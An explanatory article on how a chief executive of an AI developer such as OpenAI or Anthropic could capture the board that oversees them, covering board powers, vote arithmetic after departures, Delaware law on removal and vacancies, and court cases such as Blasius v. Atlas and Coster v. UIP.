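# Board capture at AI developers: can a chief executive reshape the body that oversees them?

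## What is an AI developer's oversight body, and what counts as capturing it?

An AI developer is a company that builds large artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. The chief executive and the executives below them form the company's management, which runs it from day to day. A board of directors, which is a small group, supervises the chief executive and can dismiss them. Some developers have also added a charity, a trust or a special committee. These are all oversight bodies, meaning that they have formal power to supervise a developer's management or to choose the people who do.

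This kind of supervision assumes that managers do not pick their own supervisors. A board is captured when the people it oversees effectively decide who sits on it.

Business scholars have worried about board capture for decades at companies with ordinary products. The worry is larger at AI developers because their own leaders warn that the technology could do serious harm. Anthropic, in the 2023 post that introduced its trust, wrote that AI might bring national security risks, economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit in September 2026. He wrote at the time that he saw a significant near-term risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to Сизов (2026),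 in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen observe that fears like these were the stated reason for the unusual corporate structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Such structures provide little protection if the chief executive chooses the people who operate them.

### What a board does

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets the basic rules for their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the company's affairs itself or directs the people who do. In large companies, it directs them. Saylor Academy's *The Board of Directors*, a textbook chapter, divides the board's work into deciding, monitoring and advising, and describes when to move from monitoring to intervening as the most important judgement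 a board makes.

Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that, before OpenAI releases a new model, the chief executive or a designated alternative first decides whether it is safe enough. The oversight body, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company and can then require changes or halt the release.

Boards also see rather little of what managers do. In their survey of the research, *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) doubted that a board could realistically detect managers' wrongdoing on its own. At best, a board depends on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press to detect it.

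The power to hire and dismiss the chief executive matters more than the board's other powers. A director who suspects that a safety report leaves something out cannot rerun the tests, but the board can replace the chief executive, who answers for the report, and everyone who works on the next one knows it. The chief executive also has reason to take the board's questions and instructions seriously, because ignoring them could lead to dismissal. Under OpenAI's original bylaws, which the nonprofit filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), officers served "at the pleasure of the Board", and the board could remove them with or without cause, subject only to any employment contract.

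Directors tend not to describe the job this way. In one questionnaire that Adams and colleagues cite, 75% of directors said that they set strategy and overall direction, 45% that they monitored top management, and only 26% that their work included succession or hiring and firing top executives. Very few of these directors were American. So the board hardly ever uses its strongest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. A company can also lose staff, customers and funding over a dismissal, and a chief executive may reasonably guess that the board will avoid it.

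### How directors get their seats

By default, stockholders elect a company's directors. At S&P 500 companies, they vote on a slate of candidates and almost always approve it, according to *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014). Stockholders can also remove directors. Directors of a Delaware stock company cannot remove a colleague, a rule that a Delaware court restated in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. Some companies slow stockholders down with a staggered board, on which directors' terms end in different years. Stockholders can then replace only part of the board at once, and they can remove a director early only for cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

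A nonprofit has no stockholders, and many nonprofits let the sitting directors elect new ones, which makes the board self-perpetuating. OpenAI began with such a board. Under its 2016 bylaws, the directors were also its only members, and only members could elect or remove a director. A majority of them could do either by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice to the others. Nobody outside a self-perpetuating board can vote out a majority once it has formed.

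Finally, directors can be elected by a body created for that purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its directors through a special class of stock.

A company can combine these arrangements. OpenAI now has a nonprofit parent, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation that controls a commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company and can replace any of them at any time. Whoever controls a majority of the Foundation's board therefore controls who sits on both boards.

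Three procedural terms matter as much as the routes themselves, because they settle how many people it takes to act.

A vacancy is an authorised seat that nobody holds, so a board with seven authorised seats and six directors has one vacancy. The rules on who may fill a vacancy vary.

A quorum is the number of directors who must attend before a vote counts. Delaware's default is a majority of the total number of directors, though bylaws may lower it to one third. A majority of those present then decides. On a full board of nine, five directors make a quorum and three of the five can carry a motion. If the bylaws lower the quorum to one third, three directors can meet and two of them can carry a motion. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws based the quorum only on the directors "then in office", so it shrank as seats emptied. With seven seats authorised and four filled, three directors could hold a valid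 meeting.

A committee is a group of directors to whom the board delegates some of its powers. In Delaware, it can have a single member and exercise nearly all of the board's authority, though it cannot change the bylaws. Control over a committee's membership can therefore matter almost as much as control over the board's.

### What directors owe, and to whom

A director is a fiduciary, which Lumen Learning defines as a person who holds power for another's benefit. At an ordinary company, directors hold that power for the stockholders and must try to raise the company's value for them over the long term.

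OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

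In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled on what directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe stockholders when they hand over control. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) summarises the case, which concerned MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash. A committee of its directors approved a rescue that would let two lenders raise their holding of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors of an ordinary company who hand over control must seek the best price for stockholders. The court dismissed the claim, holding that PBC directors need not do so because a duty to pursue price alone conflicts with their duty to balance competing interests.

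The same law gives directors wide discretion. They meet their fiduciary duties if a decision is informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

OpenAI Group's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which accompanied the company's restructuring, describes a charter provision that requires directors to consider only the mission, and no financial interest, when they decide these questions, though someone must still judge what the mission requires.

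A PBC's directors may thus put safety ahead of revenue, but within wide limits they may also choose not to. Anthropic said it created a trust because PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Because the duty is so loose, the priority a PBC gives to safety depends mostly on who its directors are.

### Capture and the things that resemble it

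Researchers define board capture differently. Coles and colleagues count a director as co-opted, or captured, if the director joined after the current chief executive took office, and they define a board's co-option as its share of such directors. *Board Capture in the Nonprofit Sector* (2025) identifies capture by a symptom, which is that executives keep their jobs longer despite poor finances. In the economic model behind CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategic Director Appointments* (2022), a manager captures a majority-vote board when an insider replaces one independent director.

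Defining capture by who chooses the directors improves on all of these definitions by identifying the part that is hard to undo. A board can reverse a poor decision, or its electors can replace the directors. Neither remedy helps much once the chief executive's allies hold a durable majority, meaning one large enough to choose its own successors and so survive ordinary turnover. An ally here is any director likely to vote with the chief executive on who sits on the board, whatever their motive, and may be expert, honest and sincerely persuaded.

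A chief executive can also capture a board without a formal right to appoint its members. If a friendly majority adopts every name the chief executive suggests, the chief executive decides who sits on the board, regardless of the bylaws.

Ordinary turnover can look like capture from outside. If a chief executive stays long enough, most of the board will eventually have joined during their tenure as earlier directors retire. Coles and colleagues studied American companies from 1996 to 2010 and found that co-option, the share of directors who joined under the current chief executive, averaged 47%. Because co-option can rise through tenure alone, they also built a version of the measure that removes the effect of the chief executive's time in office, and their results on weaker monitoring held up. High co-option is a good reason to check who picked the new directors, but it doesn't show that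 the chief executive did.

A board may also back a chief executive because the chief executive is right. This is hard to tell from capture, because either could produce a long run of unanimous votes. In a model described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, rubber-stamping can result from directors' own best voting strategies. Adams and colleagues caution more generally that a board that looks weak may be the best available answer to the problems its company faced, so anyone who proposes to fix it should first ask why the company chose it. The difference between agreement and capture is whether the directors could change their minds and keep their seats. Voting records seldom show this, though the rules on appointment and removal sometimes do.

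Control by investors differs from capture by a chief executive. Investors who elect a board may push it towards profit and away from a public mission, but the board does not oversee them, and they may be willing to dismiss a chief executive who disappoints them. Investors in OpenAI Group lack the votes to do so. When the company restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the equity and employees and other investors 47%, but the Foundation, with 26%, kept the sole right to appoint directors. Investor control and control by the chief executive overlap when the chief executive belongs to the dominant voting bloc. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its stock market listing, a company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the general vote, although that vote does not extend to the directors whom the trust elects.

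### Five tests

Motives are hard to observe and votes are ambiguous, so the practical way to look for capture is to check who holds which powers over seats on the oversight body.

- Who nominates? Whoever draws up the shortlist can settle an election before anyone votes. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, the finance scholars Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack found that companies appointed fewer independent outsiders, and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or no such committee existed.

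- Who votes? An outside electorate can correct a board that has drifted towards management. A self-perpetuating board has only itself, so the count of allies among the sitting directors matters a great deal, and so does the quorum.

- Who can remove a director? Someone who won a seat independently may still hold it at the mercy of others. In Delaware, if one class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, fellow directors could do it.

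- Who gains from an empty seat? A resignation changes the balance of a board without any vote, and the directors who remain may be able to fill the seat with someone of their choosing or simply leave it open.

- Could the board still dismiss the chief executive? This takes a majority willing to act, and it also takes a decision that holds once staff, investors and partners have reacted. OpenAI's board had the votes in November 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman, who was chief executive again within days, while most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out.

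## How can one departure give a chief executive a lasting majority?

On a self-perpetuating board, the directors in the majority choose new members. If one departure gives a group of directors a small lead, they can appoint allies and build a lasting majority.

Suppose a board has six seats, all filled. Three directors are the chief executive's allies (the chief executive may be one of them) and three are opponents. The board follows the rules in OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, so a majority can elect or remove a director.

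A majority of six is four, so a board split three to three cannot remove or appoint anyone, and the opponents cannot dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive's allies might get a fourth vote to remove an opponent who has embarrassed the company if another opponent decides that this colleague should go.

Three of the five remaining directors are allies, so they have a majority and can fill the empty seat without anyone else's vote. If they choose another ally, they will hold four of the six seats, which is enough to decide every later removal and appointment as long as all four vote together.

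| Stage | Allies | Opponents | Votes needed for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 4, so the allies must persuade one opponent |
| An opponent leaves | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The allies fill the seat | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| The allies remove a second opponent | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The allies fill that seat too | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The opponent who supplied the fourth vote has influence only once, because the allies can make every later change without that opponent's vote. An opponent who thinks ahead would refuse to remove a colleague, even one who deserved it, unless the board chose the replacement in the same vote. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), applied this reasoning to OpenAI's 2023 dispute and to its directors' failure to agree on new colleagues.

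The allies may not need to persuade anyone, because some boards can pass a motion with a majority of the directors who attend. Meta's Oversight Board has this rule and does not allow proxy votes, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). OpenAI's bylaws had the same rule, though they let directors vote by proxy in elections. On the six-seat board, if one of the three opponents misses a meeting and nobody votes in their place, the three allies outvote the other two. Under OpenAI's bylaws, the president was also the chief executive and could call a special meeting with 48 hours' notice. The notice had to give only the date, place and time.

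### Why resignation matters more than the removal rule suggests

If one of the chief executive's opponents resigns from a board split three to three, the chief executive's allies gain a three-to-two majority without a vote. They then fill the empty seat as they would after a removal.

A director can resign alone, but removing one takes the votes of four directors, one of whom must vote against their own side. Asking for that vote may warn the opponents of the plan. A bylaw requiring five votes for removal would force the allies to persuade two opponents instead of one, but it would not affect resignations.

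A chief executive who wants control of a board seat can therefore press the director who holds it to leave. The pressure might be public criticism, the threat of a lawsuit, a complaint about a conflict of interest, or an appeal to resign for the good of the company. Some of these complaints may be fair. The chief executive's allies gain just as much if an opponent leaves because of illness or a new job.

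*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) cites a count of 166 directors who publicly resigned from American listed companies between 2004 and 2006 after severe disagreements. The count excludes directors who left quietly and does not show how many of the 166 wanted to stay.

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a director's resignation takes effect when delivered, unless it specifies a later date or a triggering event. By default, the law also lets a director whose resignation takes effect on a future date vote on the successor.

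On the evenly split board, delaying a resignation gives little protection by itself. If an opponent resigns with a month's notice, they can help block an ally's appointment during that month, but the chief executive's allies can wait and then fill the seat by three votes to two. The wording of the law seems to allow a resignation that takes effect only when a successor is elected. This would give more protection because the director, unlike one who leaves immediately, would keep a vote until the board agreed on a successor.

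### The general rule

A departure lowers the number of votes needed for a majority only if the board had an even number of directors. With n sitting directors, a majority is ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down, so a board of six or seven needs four votes. If a board of six loses a director, the majority falls to three, but if a board of seven loses one, it stays at four.

When a board is evenly split, either side can gain control if the other loses one director. With 2k directors, each side has k votes and needs k + 1 for a majority. After one departure, 2k − 1 directors remain and a majority is k, which the side that lost nobody already has. That side can then fill the empty seat with an ally and hold k + 1 of 2k votes.

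Now suppose the board has an odd number of directors, 2k + 1, with k allies of the chief executive and k + 1 opponents. If an opponent leaves, each side has k votes and a majority still requires k + 1, so the chief executive gains only a tie.

| Sitting directors | Majority | Allies–opponents at the start | After one opponent leaves | After the allies try to fill the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2–3 | 2–2 | Tie, seat stays empty |
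| 6 | 4 | 3–3 | 3–2 | 4–2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3–4 | 3–3 | Tie, seat stays empty |
| 8 | 5 | 4–4 | 4–3 | 5–3 |
| 9 | 5 | 4–5 | 4–4 | Tie, seat stays empty |

More generally, if a chief executive has a allies and b opponents on the board, and the allies are level or behind, b − a + 1 opponents must leave before the allies have a majority of the remaining directors. With three allies and four opponents, two opponents must leave. An opponent who changes sides has twice the effect of one who leaves, because the allies gain a vote as the opponents lose one. In the same example, a single convert would give the allies a majority of four to three.

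The larger side can also prevent the tie if its departing member gives notice. If four of seven directors oppose the chief executive and one of them will leave in a month, the four can elect a successor before then. If that director leaves immediately, the other three can't fill the seat alone.

A chief executive may want only a tie, because dismissal takes a majority and a board that cannot decide leaves the chief executive in office. Boards do deadlock. Donaldson and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of directors reported being unable to decide some issues, and 30% had faced a dispute that threatened the company's survival.

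In an economic model by Donaldson and colleagues, deadlock can keep a chief executive in office even when every director prefers an available replacement. Directors in the model vote repeatedly, different candidates become available over time, and no majority shares the same preferences. Each director worries that a capable replacement who suits another faction will be hard to remove when their own favourite becomes available, so they all vote to keep a weak chief executive. This happens only if directors care enough about future votes.

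*Deadlock on the Board* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of the same work. It implies that a chief executive with a say over board appointments may prefer a candidate who disagrees with the other directors to a friend, because a divided board struggles to dismiss anyone.

### Other ways to gain or extend a majority

A departure helps a chief executive more when the board already has an empty seat. Suppose a board has seven authorised seats but only six directors, three allies of the chief executive and three opponents, and neither side has the fourth vote needed to fill the last seat. If an opponent resigns, the allies have a three-to-two majority and can fill both empty seats, which would give them five of the seven.

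They might also leave both seats empty, since three of five is already a majority and any newcomer might disagree with them. But the loss of one ally would then produce a tie. The choice also depends on the quorum rule. Under OpenAI's 2016 rule, which counted only sitting directors, the three allies would be a quorum. If the rule counted all seven seats, the quorum would be four, and the two opponents could stop a meeting by staying away. Their absence would not delay matters if the bylaws also let a majority act in writing, as OpenAI's did.

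Uber, the ride-hailing company, had two such seats in 2017. In 2016, its investors had given Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and then chief executive, the power to choose three directors, according to Fox Business' *Uber's Kalanick names 2 new directors to company board*. He took one of the seats himself after resigning as chief executive. Fortune (2017) reported that he filled the other two four days before a board meeting, while the board was considering cuts to his voting power. He chose Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox, and John Thain, a former chief executive of Merrill Lynch. Fortune described them as new allies. Kalanick said the board needed all its directors in place to consider important changes. Other directors disagreed about whether he had the right to appoint the two, and the investor Benchmark Capital was suing over how he had obtained that right.

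The appointments expanded Uber's board from nine directors to eleven, raising the majority from five votes to six. A proposal with five supporters and four opponents would have passed on the smaller board but failed by six to five on the larger one if both new directors had opposed it. This split is hypothetical, not a count of how Uber's directors meant to vote.

A side that already has a narrow majority can also widen it by creating seats. If a board of five has three allies and two opponents, the allies can enlarge it to seven and appoint two more allies, for a majority of five to two. Four allies would then have to leave before the opponents could take control, instead of two. By default, the Delaware Code lets sitting directors fill new seats in the same way as vacancies. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws capped the board at seven, but a majority of the directors, acting as the nonprofit's members,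 could have amended the bylaws to raise the cap. A side needs a majority before it can use this method, because a tied board cannot agree to enlarge itself.

A chief executive with a casting vote, which counts only in a tie, does not need a departure to gain a majority on an evenly split board. The Delaware Code allows a company's charter to give some directors more voting power than others. On the six-seat board, a casting vote turns three against three into four against three, and the allies can start replacing opponents immediately. On a seven-seat board where the allies are one seat behind, one opponent's departure produces a tie, which the casting vote decides. This power is more dangerous in an old clause that nobody has needed to use, because most boards would notice if a chief executive asked for it in the middle of a dispute.

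In Delaware, a director whose term has ended stays on until the board or other electors choose a successor. On the evenly split board, neither side has the four votes needed to choose one, so an opponent whose term has ended remains a director. But if a strict term limit ends the director's service on a fixed date, the effect is the same as a resignation. The side whose member's term ends first loses control, and on a staggered board everyone can foresee this years ahead.

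Renewals can also change a board gradually, without any removals. In *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups*, Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2016) studied committees of fixed size whose members decide whether to renew a colleague or replace them with a challenger. They represented each person's opinion as a point on a line and assumed that members vote for the candidate whose opinion is closer to their own.

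Suppose a committee has five members, at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The member at 1 comes up for renewal against a challenger at 6. The members at 2 and 3 prefer their colleague, while those at 4 and 5 prefer the challenger. In this model, half the other members can replace someone, so the challenger wins and the committee now runs from 2 to 6. The member at 2 then faces a challenger at 7 and loses in the same way. After five rounds, the committee runs from 6 to 10 and all the original members are gone, although no one has changed their mind.

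Alon and colleagues proved that under this rule a committee can drift without limit. Requiring even one more vote for a challenger limits the drift. In the example, the challenger at 6 would need votes from three of the four other members and would fail, and no sequence of replacements could move the middle member beyond position 13. These results describe the worst case, in which someone chooses both the member up for renewal and the challenger in order to move the committee. Few chief executives have that much control, but one who draws up the shortlist and knows when terms end has some of it.

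Control of nominations matters even when the chief executive's side lacks a majority. Suppose a seven-seat board has one vacancy, and the six remaining directors are split evenly between the chief executive's allies and opponents. The chief executive proposes three sympathetic candidates. The opponents can block all three and leave the seat empty. But if one opponent thinks the board needs a seventh member and accepts the least objectionable candidate, the allies gain a four-to-three majority.

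In the model by Donaldson and colleagues, letting sitting directors influence appointments can benefit stockholders by preventing deadlock, because directors who expect to be in the majority later have less reason to block a good decision now. But insiders with complete control over appointments would fill the board with people who share their biases, so Donaldson and colleagues conclude that stockholders should give up just enough power to prevent deadlock.

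Finally, a majority can move decisions to a committee. On a board split five to four, the five can create a committee of three and fill it from their own side. Under Delaware's default rules, two of the three make a quorum, and if only two attend, both must agree. Two of the nine directors can then exercise most of the board's powers.

A committee can also outlast the majority that created it. Say an opponent on the six-seat board resigns, and the allies use their three-to-two majority to create a safety oversight committee made up of allies. They later fill the vacancy with someone respected who turns out to side with the opponents, leaving the board split three to three. Under a rule like the one in OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, a majority of sitting directors decides how committee members are appointed and removed. Neither side has the four votes needed to change the committee, so it stays as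 it is.

### The opponents can do the same

The same arithmetic works for the chief executive's opponents. If one of the three allies resigns, the opponents lead by three to two, fill the seat and hold four of the six seats. They can then dismiss the chief executive, remove the remaining allies, elect only people who agree with them, and enlarge the board or fill its committees.

That would not be board capture, because the people being supervised would not be choosing their supervisors. But no outside electorate could correct these directors if they were wrong about the chief executive or anything else. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the directors were protecting independent oversight or simply wanted control, since they would take the same steps either way.

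If a seat passes from one side to the other, a board split three against three becomes four against two. Each side therefore has reason to reject even a good candidate proposed by the other, which makes compromise difficult, and both may prefer to leave the seat empty. In the model by Donaldson and colleagues, stockholders do better with a divided board when directors' biases are small. When the biases are large, they do better with a board whose majority agrees, because a badly divided board blocks too many good decisions.

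### How far the arithmetic holds

Real directors are less predictable than this. They change their minds, and someone who supports the chief executive on product launches may oppose them on who should sit on the board. Blocs may form over one decision and dissolve after it, so a count of three against three often describes only the last important vote.

When blocs are loose and directors judge each question separately, a takeover is easier to start but its result is less secure. An opponent may well vote to remove a colleague over specific misconduct. But allies may also vote against the chief executive on some questions, and with four of six seats they have no votes to spare. If each ally independently votes with the chief executive nine times in ten, and no opponent ever does, four allies will deliver the four votes needed only about 66% of the time. With five allies, the figure is about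 92%. A chief executive who wanted a secure majority would therefore have reason to seek more than four allies.

The new appointee's vote is the least certain. The chief executive's allies depend on this director for their fourth vote, and the other three allies cannot remove the appointee without help from an opponent. The chief executive's own choice can therefore become the director whose agreement both sides need. How much this protects the board depends on whether the appointee wants to use that leverage, and a chief executive who chose carefully may have picked someone who does not.

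## What does the law allow, and who can stop a chief executive?

Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, allows most of the moves that can turn a narrow lead on a board into a lasting majority. Organisations write many of their own rules about board seats, and judges mostly step in when directors use those rules to frustrate an election. This protects stockholders fairly well, but it protects a charity whose directors elect one another much less.

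### Removing a director

Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code lets the holders of a majority of a stock company's shares remove any director, with or without cause. There are exceptions for staggered boards, for directors elected by a single class of stock, and for companies with cumulative voting, which lets stockholders put all their votes behind one candidate. Under cumulative voting, a minority large enough to elect a director can usually protect that director from removal without cause.

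Directors cannot vote to remove one another, so people who want a critic gone may try to abolish the critic's seat instead. An investor called Crown attempted something similar at EMAK, a marketing company. *Crown EMAK Partners* describes how Crown, which could appoint two directors, backed a bylaw cutting the board to three seats, which would have given its appointees a majority. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, struck down the bylaw in 2010, according to Mondaq.

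Bylaws cannot make directors harder to remove either. Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, had a bylaw that required more than a simple majority of stockholders to remove a director. The Court of Chancery struck it down too, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017).

A nonprofit has no shares, and Delaware has no separate statute for such "nonstock" corporations. Most of the ordinary corporate rules apply to them, with "members" in place of "stockholders", so a majority of the members can remove a director. If neither the charter nor the bylaws define the members, the Delaware Code treats whoever elects the board as the members. On a self-perpetuating board, those people are the directors, so they can vote out a colleague, which directors of a stock company cannot do. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws explicitly gave directors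 this power, but they would probably have had it under the statute anyway.

The double role also lets a majority act quickly. When directors act as a board without a meeting, all of them must sign. Unless the charter provides otherwise, members can act without a meeting or advance notice if a majority signs, but they must promptly tell the members who did not sign. Four directors on a board of six could therefore remove another director overnight by signing as members.

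A charity might want to require five out of six votes to remove a director. After the Nutrisystem ruling, a bylaw requiring this could be void, because section 141(k) also covers nonstock corporations unless the charter provides otherwise. The rule would be safer in the charter.

### Filling the empty seat

Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, section 223 of the Delaware Code lets a majority of the directors still in office fill a vacancy, even if that majority is too small for a quorum. A sole remaining director can also fill one. Opponents of a chief executive can halt ordinary business by staying away to deny the board a quorum, but if two opponents and three of the chief executive's allies remain on a seven-seat board, the allies seem able to fill both vacancies without them.

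If one class of stock elects certain directors, the default rule lets only those directors fill vacancies among their seats, so a chief executive's allies in other seats cannot choose the replacements.

Stockholders eventually vote on any director the board appoints. A company can leave up to thirteen months between annual meetings, according to *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), a law review note on removal. On a staggered board, though, the appointee stays until that seat's next scheduled election, which may be almost three years away.

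Stockholders with at least 10% of the votes can ask the court to order an election sooner, but only if the directors in office fill less than a majority of the board's seats. This would achieve little on a self-perpetuating board, because the only voters in the new election would be the few remaining directors. Any one of them could probably apply, since each would hold more than 10% of the memberships.

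### When a legal move is still invalid

Delaware judges can undo a corporate action they find inequitable, even if it breaks no rule. The principle comes from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971). When a group of stockholders was preparing to challenge the company's board, the directors moved the annual meeting to an earlier date and a more remote place. They argued that neither the statute nor the bylaws forbade this. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the original date, holding that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible".

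The directors in *Blasius v. Atlas* (1988) had better motives. Atlas had seven directors and room for fifteen. Blasius, a stockholder, asked the other stockholders to expand the board to fifteen and elect eight new directors, who would have outnumbered the existing seven. The directors quickly added two seats and filled them with people friendly to management. Blasius could then add only six directors to a board of nine, and because the board was staggered, it would have had to win a second election to take control.

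The judge, William Allen, accepted that the directors sincerely thought Blasius's plan could bankrupt the company, but he ruled against them. He held that a board that sets out to frustrate an election needs a compelling justification, and that believing it knows better than the stockholders is not enough.

*Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc* (Seitz, 2023), a ruling by Delaware's chief justice, reviews these cases and several later ones. In 2003, Delaware's Supreme Court rejected an expansion of Liquid Audio's board from five seats to seven, which would have kept a challenger from gaining control. In 2016, the Court of Chancery blocked a board's reduction of the number of seats up for election from three to one.

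Timing mattered in all of these cases. Seitz remarks that the circumstances would have been different if Atlas's board had added its seats "on a clear day", before anyone was challenging it. A chief executive's allies will therefore find it much easier to defend enlarging the board if they do it before a dispute begins.

### Coster v. UIP

The case that Seitz was deciding concerned a board that issued stock to an ally to break a deadlock, and won.

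Three founders started UIP, a property services company in Washington, D.C., in 2007 with a third of the shares each. One left in 2011 and gave up his shares, so Steven Schwat and Wout Coster held half each. In 2013, Coster told his colleagues that he had leukaemia. He negotiated to sell his half to two senior executives, including Peter Bonnell, to whom the company had repeatedly promised shares. They drew up non-binding terms for a $2.125 million sale but never completed it. Coster died in April 2015, and his widow, Marion Coster, inherited his stake.

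Marion Coster was short of money and spent the next three years trying to get a buyout or a steady income. In April 2018, she called a stockholders' meeting to elect new directors. The board had five seats, but only Schwat, Bonnell and the chief financial officer sat on it. Schwat had as many votes as Coster and used them to defeat all her motions. Later that day, the three directors abolished the two empty seats. A second meeting in June also ended in a tie, and the three stayed on because nobody had elected successors.

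Marion Coster then asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, a neutral outsider who could break the tie, and to give that person full control of the company. UIP earned its revenue from contracts with property ventures, and appointing such a powerful custodian would have let the other parties end many of those contracts.

The board responded by selling Bonnell a third of the company for $41,289.67. It based the price on its own valuation, which put the whole company at $123,869 for a buyer who would not control it. Marion Coster's valuation the year before had been $7.3 million. The sale cut her stake from half to a third, so she could no longer block a vote. That ended the tie, and the court had no reason to appoint a custodian.

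She sued to cancel the sale. The Court of Chancery upheld it in 2020 because the price and the process were fair. In 2021, the Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling that a fair price did not excuse interference with her vote. The Court of Chancery then found that the directors had wanted to weaken her bargaining position, but also to protect the contracts, keep an essential employee and honour an old promise to him. It upheld the sale again, and in June 2023 the Supreme Court agreed.

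Seitz's ruling set the test that now applies when a stockholder challenges a board for interfering with an election or a contest for control. The board must prove that it faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and that its motives were not selfish. It must also show that its response was reasonable, went no further than necessary, and did not coerce stockholders or take away their vote.

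UIP's board passed the court's review partly because Marion Coster could still outvote Schwat if Bonnell sided with her, and Bonnell had disagreed with Schwat about business before. The judges also counted it in the board's favour that it could have given Schwat outright control by giving him one extra share, but did not.

A chief executive could take some encouragement from this, because the board sold stock to one of its own members during a fight over seats, partly to weaken the other side, and the sale stood. But the lower court called the circumstances "exceptionally unique", and a large AI developer would probably struggle to show that a tie-breaker threatened its existence.

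The test also assumes that stockholders have a vote a board might obstruct. When four of a charity's six directors vote out another, they are themselves the electorate, so they obstruct nobody's vote. The removed director might find more help in a 2021 ruling, which Seitz cites, that voided a board's decisions because some directors had deceived another to create a quorum. That ruling would cover deception, but not a majority that simply uses its votes.

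### Contested seats and deadlock

Under section 225, any stockholder or director, or an officer whose own position is in dispute, can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who holds a seat. The court can rule on an election, appointment, removal or resignation, and it can order a new election. It handles these cases faster than ordinary lawsuits, but their scope is narrow. According to Fox Rothschild's *Challenges to Director Elections, Appointments, Removals or Resignations Under Section 225*, they typically address whether someone is properly on the board. A director who resigned under heavy criticism could challenge the resignation, but would probably lose if they had signed and delivered it freely.

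In *Rainbow Mountain, Inc. v. Begeman*, Fioravanti (2025) applied these rules to a nonstock corporation that a family had set up to hold 97.6 acres in Virginia. In May 2017, nine relatives signed a consent that removed the whole board and elected a new one. Five of them had claimed voting membership nine days earlier. The corporation's lawyer rejected both the consent and the new memberships, and the old board carried on. Two months later, it tried to expel one of the relatives who had signed.

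In August 2025, seven years after the case began, Judge Fioravanti of the Court of Chancery held that the consent had validly replaced the board, so the expulsion had no effect. He ordered a new election supervised by a court officer. The case shows that a nonprofit's majority can use new members the way UIP's board used new stock.

The court itself can also remove a director, but only one who already has a felony conviction connected with their duties or a judgment against them for disloyalty to the corporation. The court must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. Without a conviction, those seeking removal must therefore win two lawsuits, first to establish disloyalty and then to remove the director.

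Section 226 allows the court to appoint a custodian in a deadlock. Any stockholder can apply if the stockholders are too divided to elect successors to directors whose terms have ended, or if a split among the directors threatens the business with irreparable injury and the stockholders cannot end it. In *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, the court appointed a custodian for a company near collapse whose six directors had deadlocked, according to the law firm Morris James.

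On a self-perpetuating board, the directors are the members, so any one of them should be able to apply for a custodian. A chief executive who relies on a three-to-three tie to keep the job therefore risks giving an outsider the deciding vote. The chief executive's opponents take the same risk, since nobody knows which side a custodian will favour.

### Who may sue

Stockholders can ask a court to decide who holds a board seat or to appoint a custodian, and they can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. Before suing, they can inspect some company records, although the statute mostly limits them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A sitting director can examine the books more freely, for any purpose reasonably related to the job. A dissenting director who resigns loses that access when they might need evidence.

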